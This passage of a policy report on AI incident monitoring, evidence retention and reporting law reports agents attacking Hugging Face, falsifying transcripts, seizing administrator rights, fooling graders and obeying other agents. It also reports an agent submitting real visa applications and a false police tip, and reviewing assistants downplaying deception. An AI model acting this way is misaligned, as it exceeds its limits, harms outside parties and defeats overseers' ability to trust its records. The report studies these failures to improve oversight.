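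To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, partly because the temporary environments in which agents ran had been reset, so METR estimates that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity.

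When OpenAI fixed its internal system on 6 July, it switched to a fresh copy, which permanently erased the messages that agents had left in the old one. The repair was sensible, but it destroyed evidence of how the behaviour had started. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch. The transcripts also lacked the time of each action. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct those times within the available time and computing budget, so METR estimated them and checked its method against the exact times of 20 actions.

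Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting a message or rewriting a transcript afterwards, but it could not rule this out. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained administrator's rights over the system that held them.

The investigators also could not read most of their material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.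 They also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. One summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. When METR asked a second assistant to review the act, that assistant suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the agent had obtained approval from the other agents. METR found no sign that its assistants had lied, but doubts that it would have noticed if they had.

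The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, so METR could not run it to see whether it would behave the same way again. METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, though it suspects that some outside process shut them down. With those agents stopped, the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the rest.

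The main open question is what in the models' training made them behave like this. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers, but METR had no mandate to investigate this. According to The Decoder, METR believes that to answer such questions, outside researchers must be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes.

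### Are these gaps typical?

One incident at one company cannot show how common such gaps are. The broadest survey of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as AI 800-4 by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from outside government. It also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through their citations and suggestions from workshop participants. Two reviewers then sorted the material from the workshops and papers by theme.

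A company might monitor six things about a deployed AI system: whether it still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people and the system affect each other, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects on people are. The company may monitor some of these well and others not at all. Software firms have long watched for outages and have mature tools for doing so, but there is no similar tradition of detecting when a model is deceiving its operator.

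NIST's *New Report* summarises the findings and lists the main difficulties. Methods for detecting deceptive behaviour are underexplored, and companies struggle to notice when a system's performance slowly gets worse. Logs are scattered across the many machines and firms involved in running a modern AI product. Ways of sharing information about incidents are immature, and competition discourages careful oversight. Participants also disagreed or were unsure about basic matters, such as how often to monitor and how to divide the work between people and software.

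Workshops like these can identify problems but can't measure their extent. Practitioners find fragmented logs a serious obstacle, but the workshops don't establish how many companies have them or how many incidents went unexplained as a result. The work also covers only an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, so it leaves out effects on society at large.

Another NIST workshop, on 14 May 2026, brought together more than 400 people to discuss how organisations handle incidents once they know of them. It covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which NIST published in the autumn as Internal Report 8621, identifies work still to be done, including collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and deciding which duties fall to developers, deployers and users. NIST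 also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents. The workshop took place two months before the Hugging Face attack, so these gaps were already known when it happened.

### Why monitors miss incidents

Automatic monitoring misses many incidents even in ordinary operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents are mostly faults in the service, such as slow or failed responses, which a cloud company has strong commercial reasons to look for. When an agent sends a false tip to the police through a web form, there is no fault in the service because the form is submitted successfully.

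Monitors can only flag behavior that somebody has thought to describe, so they can miss the unexpected things agents do. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

An example with invented figures shows why the volume matters. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and in ten of them an agent breaks its limits. A monitor catches nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless tasks. Staff will receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, the developer needs about 42 people working eight-hour days just to check them. The developer will be tempted to raise the threshold for an alert, and the monitor will then catch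 fewer than nine of the real cases.

A second AI system could sort the alerts, but METR's experience with its reading assistants suggests that such a system may dismiss what it should report. The October 2026 joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists "validate and secure monitors" as a separate practice, and Johnson notes that the agencies warn against relying on AI alone to restrain the models under test. However, the agencies offer no easy substitute, and people who check only a sample will miss rare events.

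Developers can still do better at modest cost. OpenAI plans to have software read its agents' written reasoning. Many of the agents in the July attack discussed their actions openly in such reasoning and acknowledged that they were outside their task. The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July, so a monitor reading their reasoning could have raised the alarm about three days before the attack. That would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alarm. OpenAI had noticed a problem in late May, but this did not prevent the attack.

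Developers can also learn of incidents from the people and organisations affected. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did, and Philadelphia's police had the false tip in their files for two months. The joint guidance recommends that organisations set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, but outsiders can use it only if they suspect an AI agent was involved and know whose it is.

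### Records in several hands

Suppose that somebody does notice. The next task is to work out what happened, and for a product in ordinary use the records will be in several places. In the case of the tenant whom a screening agent confused with someone else, they would be spread roughly like this:

| Record | What it would show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the agent was asked and what it recommended | Software firm, perhaps also the host |
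| Tool calls | Which court pages the agent opened | Software firm |
| Model version | Which model produced the recommendation | Developer or host |
| Permissions | What else the agent could have reached | Software firm |
| Human approvals | Whether a clerk checked the result | Letting agency |
| The website's own log | What the court's site actually showed the agent | Court |

The tenant has a rejection email. An investigator would need to match the other records to one another, which works only if they share something like a common reference number and accurate times. METR had trouble ordering actions even within one company's records, and four organisations may each use their own clock and way of naming a session.

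Often the records do not exist. Amazon Web Services (2026), the largest cloud company, warns in slides on NIST's website that customers lack logs of prompts and responses, histories of model versions and traces of how agents reached their decisions. It says of such evidence: "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." Amazon sells storage and logging, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, tells small businesses much the same thing.

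An organisation can also keep logs that it cannot readily use, such as a million unindexed files on a supplier's server. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the US cybersecurity agency now wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether staff can use the logs when an attack comes.

### Logs that expire, change or cannot be replayed

A log is only useful if it still exists when the incident is discovered. Anthropic noticed the false tip about two months after its model sent it. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might have had no records to investigate, and quite possibly would never have noticed the tip. The wait is often longer for incidents that reach the press. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of nearly four months. A software firm that keeps its logs for three months would have lost the early evidence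 in most of those cases.

Someone may also alter a log. The usual defence is to store it on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones. The machine can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. Editing an old entry then changes its code and every later one when they are recalculated, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the edit.

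This protects an entry once the machine has stored it, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing a false entry in the first place. METR found falsified entries in 7% of its transcripts. They can be caught by comparing them with a second record that the agent can't influence. If all of an agent's internet traffic has to pass through one monitored gateway, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, the gateway's log shows what actually left the network.

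The same guidance recommends single-use infrastructure, meaning environments that the operator deletes after each run. This makes it harder for agents to coordinate, because they can't leave anything behind for later agents. It also deletes anything that nobody has copied out. Such resets already caused some of the gaps in METR's transcripts.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, as Rao and colleagues point out, so rerunning a failed task once proves little either way. Investigators would have to repeat the task many times, with the same model, instructions and tools, to see how often the fault recurs. By then the developer may have replaced the model, sometimes under the same product name, and the software firm may have rewritten its instructions. Investigators could then have a complete log of what the agent did in the tenant's case and still be unable to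 test why it did so.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving every version a fixed label, recording that label with each output and keeping old versions available to investigators. But a company has good reason to restrict access to a model that has just broken into another firm. OpenAI encrypted its research model in that situation, which at least preserves it for later study.

### Tracing an action to an agent

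Hugging Face had detailed evidence of what the intruders had done but no idea who they were. This is common in cybersecurity because attackers hide their identity. In this case, though, the intruders were AI agents, and nothing in their requests identified their operator, a well-known company that did not intend to attack anybody and would have stopped them if it had known.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared technical systems that would make such a connection possible. An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents when it deals with a website, a company or another agent. The label would link to a record of facts such as what kind of system the agent is, who operates it and what certificates it holds. A further step, identity binding, ties the agent to a person or company answerable for it, for instance through a digital signature that only the operator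 could make.

An identifier might have helped with the visa applications. Anthropic was testing Claude on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, Claude found the real form and submitted that. If Claude's browser had sent an identifier with every request, the State Department's site could have looked it up, identified the visitor as an agent being tested, and refused the application. If the site had accepted it anyway, an official who later found an odd, incomplete application would have known whom to call. The department could also have counted the requests from the same operator and noticed the first few in May, before the rest followed in August.

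Agent identifiers would help most with accidents. A criminal who runs an open-weight model at home will omit the identifier or use a stolen one, and an agent that uses someone else's password will look like that person. Websites could refuse visitors without an identifier, but they would first have to tell agents from people. Requiring identification from every visitor would end anonymous use of the web. Websites could instead ask for identifiers only for actions that have consequences, such as making a payment or submitting an official application. An operator can also attach the identifier at the gateway through which its agents reach the internet, where the agents cannot remove it. Getting thousands of websites and operators to agree on one format would be harder.

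Chan and colleagues also suggest that agents could file incident reports themselves. An agent involved in an incident has the details at hand and can record them within seconds. A screening agent that finds two people with the same name but different dates of birth could report the near miss to the software firm, which would otherwise never hear of it. An agent could also report others, such as a stranger's agent that asks it for a password.

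The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt that agents would reliably report incidents. METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, so a developer could not treat a lack of reports as a sign that nothing was wrong. Still, one honest report from any of some 1,200 agents would have been enough to alert OpenAI, if the agents had had somewhere to send it and a person had read it. Agents might also send many mistaken reports, or malicious ones about a competitor's product, so their reports would need the same checking as reports from people.

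### What government and industry want companies to keep

According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. Two documents from 2026 are meant to fill that gap, but both are voluntary.

The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In the respond stage, organisations are to "collect, retain, and analyze" evidence. According to Hoefer's summary, they should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and write a report afterwards. They should also strengthen their controls before they let agents resume work. This matters because agents may find another weakness after one is fixed, as OpenAI's did soon after its restart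 on 7 July.

The guidance also covers near misses, so an organisation that follows it must preserve records of events that did no harm. These records are the easiest to discard because nobody is complaining about the events. During the July outage, OpenAI should have kept every message the agents had written, but its repair deleted them.

SAFE, an industry proposal for a framework for reporting incidents with AI agents, is backed by more than 120 organisations, and its sponsors were still asking for comments in August 2026. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, organisations would have to preserve nine categories of evidence after a reportable event. These include the agent's prompts, execution traces, tool calls, identity and permissions, and any human approvals of its actions. Approval records are easy to forget but often decisive, because they would show whether the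 letting agency's clerk ever looked at the tenant's file or just clicked "accept" 300 times in an afternoon.

TinyFish objects that such a list also determines which events count. If an organisation lacks the listed evidence, even a serious event may never enter the system. The objection is strong for people outside the companies, such as the tenant, who could not supply one of the items that TinyFish names. A scheme could address this by accepting reports with little evidence and requiring whoever operated the agent to produce the rest.

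A duty to preserve evidence after an event also doesn't help if nothing was recorded beforehand. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, therefore sets out a minimum for everyday logging: prompts, outputs, tool calls, queries to any databases the system retrieves information from, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. This list overlaps heavily with what TinyFish reports of SAFE, which suggests that engineers broadly agree on which records they would want. The Alliance's list omits the model version, without which nobody can rerun the event.

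### How long to keep it

The arguments against keeping everything are privacy and, less convincingly, the cost of storage. METR's 1,300 transcripts were a huge amount for people to read, but if each had ten million tokens of about four characters, they would total about 52 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Complete copies of the environments in which agents worked would take up far more space, as would the logs of a product with a billion users. Even so, analysis is likely to cost more than storage. METR used about $400,000 worth of model time to examine a few days of activity, and it still had to accept much of the result without being able to check it.

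Privacy is the harder problem. The screening agent's logs contain credit histories and court records, including those of people it confused with somebody else. Chatbot logs contain what users say about their illnesses and marriages. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts that logging conflicts with privacy obligations, and advises companies to keep logging but protect the logs as sensitive data. Good security reduces the risk of theft, but it does not stop the company itself, or a court or government with the power to demand the logs, from using them for purposes that users never expected.

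How strong the reasons are for deleting a log depends largely on whose data it contains. When a developer tests its own agents on artificial tasks, as OpenAI was doing in July, the transcripts contain few facts about private individuals, so there is little reason to delete them within a year or two. The same is true of gateway logs that show which outside systems an agent contacted. There is far more reason to delete a teenager's conversation with a chatbot, which may contain many private details.

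For the products in between, a company can keep some parts of its records longer than others. It might store the time, model version, tool and agent identifier for each action for two years, and the text of prompts and outputs for three months. When a complaint or an alert arrives, it would stop deleting records of the sessions involved. In the tenant's case, the firm could still show after a year that the agent had opened a court page and which model it had used, even if the page's contents had been deleted.

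Such a scheme fails when a complaint arrives after the text has been deleted and the bare facts do not explain the error. A lender or landlord could reduce that risk by telling people promptly that an AI system was used in the decision and how long they have to ask for the record, so that those with the most to lose can help preserve the evidence.

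## What must be reported by law, and what falls outside?

A developer that has noticed an incident and kept the evidence can often still choose whether to tell anyone. Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of a test environment. California has required some reports since January 2026, New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. These laws all leave out much, including most of what went wrong in the summer of 2026.

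### Three states, one definition

California's law, SB 53, followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which a state working group argued for an approach it called "trust but verify". The group's recommendations included channels for reporting the effects of AI after its release, according to Government Technology. The legislature chose something narrower. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. They must report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online collection of AI laws, lists four kinds:

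- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

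A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

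New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. The amendments brought its main definitions close to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, recipients and penalties. The table compares them with the two European duties.

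| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation | Anonymised yearly summary for lawmakers, from January 2027 |
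| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same, from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million | The same, from January 2029 |
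| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No regular summary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | Each member state decides | No regular summary |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), another law firm's summary, is the source for the Illinois penalties. The Act gives large developers until January 2028 to publish safety frameworks and commission audits, but it does not delay incident reporting in the same way.

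In all three states, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. If the attack had been reportable, that would have been before both California's deadline of 4 August and a 72-hour deadline of 23 July. A deadline would have made more difference to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI did not disclose for about a month.

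Every frontier developer must report, but California and New York can fine only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller start-up that rented enough computing power to cross the training threshold would have to report but could not be fined for failing to. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it can fine.

Members of the public may also send in reports, but state officials are required to review only those from developers. The form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which few outsiders could answer.

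All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Lawmakers receive a yearly summary without company names, and the first is due in California on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers. A sentence saying that one company lost control of a model in a particular month could identify the company, so officials may keep the summaries vague. The first summary may also be very short, because Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition.

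If the federal government adopts an equivalent standard, developers could follow it instead of the state rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). New York would still require a copy of each report. California's statute does not, so a report could go to a federal agency without reaching the state, and the state's summary would be incomplete. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits.

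### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count in California

In the July attack, agents carried out a cyberattack with nobody supervising them and evaded their developer's control. SB 53 names both, but the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

That conclusion is easy to follow from the statute's wording for three of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures somebody. The same condition applies to tampering with model weights. A catastrophic risk would have materialised only if the attack had caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and the known harm comes nowhere near that.

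Whether the agents' deception had to be reported is more debatable. METR found that agents had falsified records and tried to fool the software they believed would grade them. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and was not trying to make them deceive it, so the exception for tests may not apply. The deception would still have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 gives no method for judging that. A developer could argue that a few small experiments with false log entries do not make a disaster with 50 victims more likely. A critic could answer that agents willing to attack another company and falsify records give good reason to expect worse. The developer judges this first, and if it decides that the definition does not apply, the state may never get to review that decision.

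Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

### Europe's two duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require a minimum of 50 victims. If a user killed himself after a chatbot had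 encouraged him for weeks, the developer might well have to report the death in Europe, but the three state laws would not cover it unless the developer had also lost control of the model.

The Hugging Face attack fits this definition poorly too. Fischer and Presta note that it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property, at least on one reading. OpenAI still reported it to the AI Office, probably because the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission also enforces the Act and has had the power to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026. OpenAI had also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes a commitment to submit a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Because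 the attack was already public, reporting it carried little risk for OpenAI, while failing to report it could have led to a fine.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. The Office may now have to decide whether the Act required a report at all, since it will be hard to penalise a company for an inadequate report that it didn't have to make. If the Office finds that the duty applied, other developers would also have to report serious break-ins by their agents, even when nobody is hurt.

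Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people's credit. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if somebody dies and 15 days in most other cases. Under a separate article, businesses that use a high-risk system must inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. None of the American laws places a duty on businesses that deploy a model.

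The Act set the start date at 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal did not rewrite Article 73, but it would delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, a provider has little to report under Article 73. Even once they apply, Article 73 might not help the wrongly rejected tenant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not private letting, so much would depend on whether a regulator regarded the screening product as a way of scoring credit.

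### OpenAI's request and California's next attempt

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

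OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition includes near misses. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which had embarrassed OpenAI, and probably the hacking of three companies by Google's Gemini. It would not have covered the visa applications and false police tip that Anthropic's agents filed, because they used forms that were open to anybody.

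Newsom responded on 18 September with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order told state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws and to recommend further measures. Neither law changes what developers must report. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

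The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations released on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It mentions "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. California's reporting law had not required anyone to report these incidents to the state.

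Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced a series of AI bills in December, on the first day of the new session. The bills are still proposals. Lawmakers want to make companies report losing control of an agent, and one wants to write a threshold of a single death into law, according to La (2026), in *Is one death from AI too many?*. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from 2028. In Congress, a bipartisan draft that had not yet been formally introduced would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, Newsweek reports.

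### What the White House demanded

The federal government made a much broader demand with a much weaker legal basis. In October 2026, after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

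The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, and it seems to have had no basis in statute. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required such reports. The nearest thing to a commitment is an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with the White House in September, promising four layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called it "morally binding". Companies may well comply anyway, because they have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government, but it is unclear which law a company would break by refusing.

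The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, is to build the reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. Fischer and Presta report that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report at the end of November.

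### How high should the threshold be?

The usual argument for a high threshold is that officials who receive thousands of trivial reports will miss the important ones. SB 53's preamble also mentions limiting the burden on smaller companies. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, approves of the law's focus on demonstrated risks over hypothetical harms. It adds that experts have not yet agreed on what counts as dangerous behaviour by a model, and that the reporting rules should produce the information lawmakers need to refine the law. The case for narrow rules has some merit, because a vague duty to report "unsafe" behaviour would leave each company to guess what qualifies, and cautious companies would look worse than careless ones simply because they reported more.

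The current reporting threshold yields almost no information. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others published in November 2026, describes SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is supposed to help lawmakers decide when to act by making companies disclose evidence. For most kinds of incident, however, it requires a report only after somebody has died or been injured, which is too late to do much to resolve the dilemma.

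The Carnegie report concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. It counts how incident reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape the state's risk management for years. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

If a thousand agents had escaped their limits over the summer of 2026, which is within the range that some of the companies' own researchers thought possible, officials would have had a thousand reports to read and sort. At half a day each, that is 500 working days, or about eight people for three months, which a state the size of California could afford. The objection that officials would receive too many reports is much stronger against a duty to report every harmful answer by a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. It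 is therefore a better argument for choosing reportable events carefully than for a threshold of 50 casualties. One candidate for a reportable event is the control incident, as defined in the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026. If the law had required reports of such incidents, the Hugging Face attack, the visa applications and probably the false police tip would all have qualified.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal problems before anyone is hurt. But the developers write the assessments themselves, and Moses complains that companies' own risk reports have underestimated threats and left out cases of agents going rogue.

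A lower threshold would not solve the problem of checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press stories, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The 2026 incidents partly support this objection, since Google disclosed what Gemini had done only when a newspaper asked.

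New York could expand its reporting requirements fastest. Its new office may consider additional requirements by regulation, including information on what happens after a critical safety incident, so it may not have to wait for the legislature to pass another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. That duty does not extend to the law's other definitions, including that of a critical safety incident.

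### Harm that none of these laws would catch

Even with a much lower threshold, the laws would not cover some companies and events. The three state laws apply to frontier developers, so they place no duty on the software firm that built the screening product, the letting agency, or the cloud company that hosts the model. A company that trains a model with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duty either, however much damage the model does. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models but do not require it. The American and European definitions both mostly exclude near misses and flaws found before they cause harm.

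The words "single incident" also exclude harm that adds up across separate events. If a popular chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the number of deaths would exceed the threshold in the state laws, but each death would be a separate event, and the states' list of conduct doesn't include encouraging suicide. In Europe, the developer might have to report each death if somebody traced it to the chatbot, but nobody would have to report the pattern.

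If a tenant-screening product wrongly rejected ten thousand applicants across many cities and months, the errors would leave even less trace. No applicant would die, each would lose one flat, and the total might be visible only to a firm with no obligation to count it. The European rules on fundamental rights come closest to covering such a case, but they too depend on somebody recognising a breach.

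Other effects build up gradually, with no single incident that anyone could report. For example, employers may hire fewer junior translators, or pupils who rely on a chatbot may learn less than they otherwise would. Developers cannot see these changes in their logs, and lowering the casualty threshold in a reporting law would not reveal them. To detect them, somebody would have to measure how people use AI and compare that with changes in wages, test scores or health.

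## What is known about how AI is used and what it changes, and who controls the data?

To detect such gradual effects, researchers need to link usage data to impact data, which measure what AI use changes in the world, and then rule out other explanations for any change they find. Developers hold most of the usage data.

| Effect on | What a developer can see | Where the outcome shows up | What else could explain a change |
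|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks that people bring to a chatbot | Payrolls and employment statistics | Interest rates, trade, a firm's own fortunes |
| Learning | Requests for help with schoolwork | Exam results | Teaching, absence, changes to the exams |
| Mental health | Signs of distress in conversations | Medical records and deaths | Illness that began before the person used a chatbot |
| Fraud | Accounts it closes for misuse | Bank losses and police reports | Older kinds of fraud, more victims coming forward |
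| Public debate | Questions about politics | Surveys of what people believe | Television, social media, events |

### How Clio summarises conversations

Users send chatbots millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read, and many of those messages are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, without anyone reading them. Suppose the tenant who lost a flat over a mix-up of names asks Claude to help write a complaint, and gives a name and address. Clio would handle the conversation in six steps:

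1. A model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. Here the answer might be "draft a complaint about a rejected rental application".
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into clusters. It sets a number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
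3. Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, perhaps "Write letters to landlords and letting agencies".
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad heading such as housing and work down.

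To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to categorize, because people write less tidily than models and often change the subject. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions.

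Clio would record that somebody wanted help with a complaint, but not whether the tenant ever found a flat. It also can't find a single extreme case, because step 3 removes anything rare. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it therefore switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one such search, Clio found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the conversations revealed a spam operation, which Anthropic shut down.

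### What the companies have found

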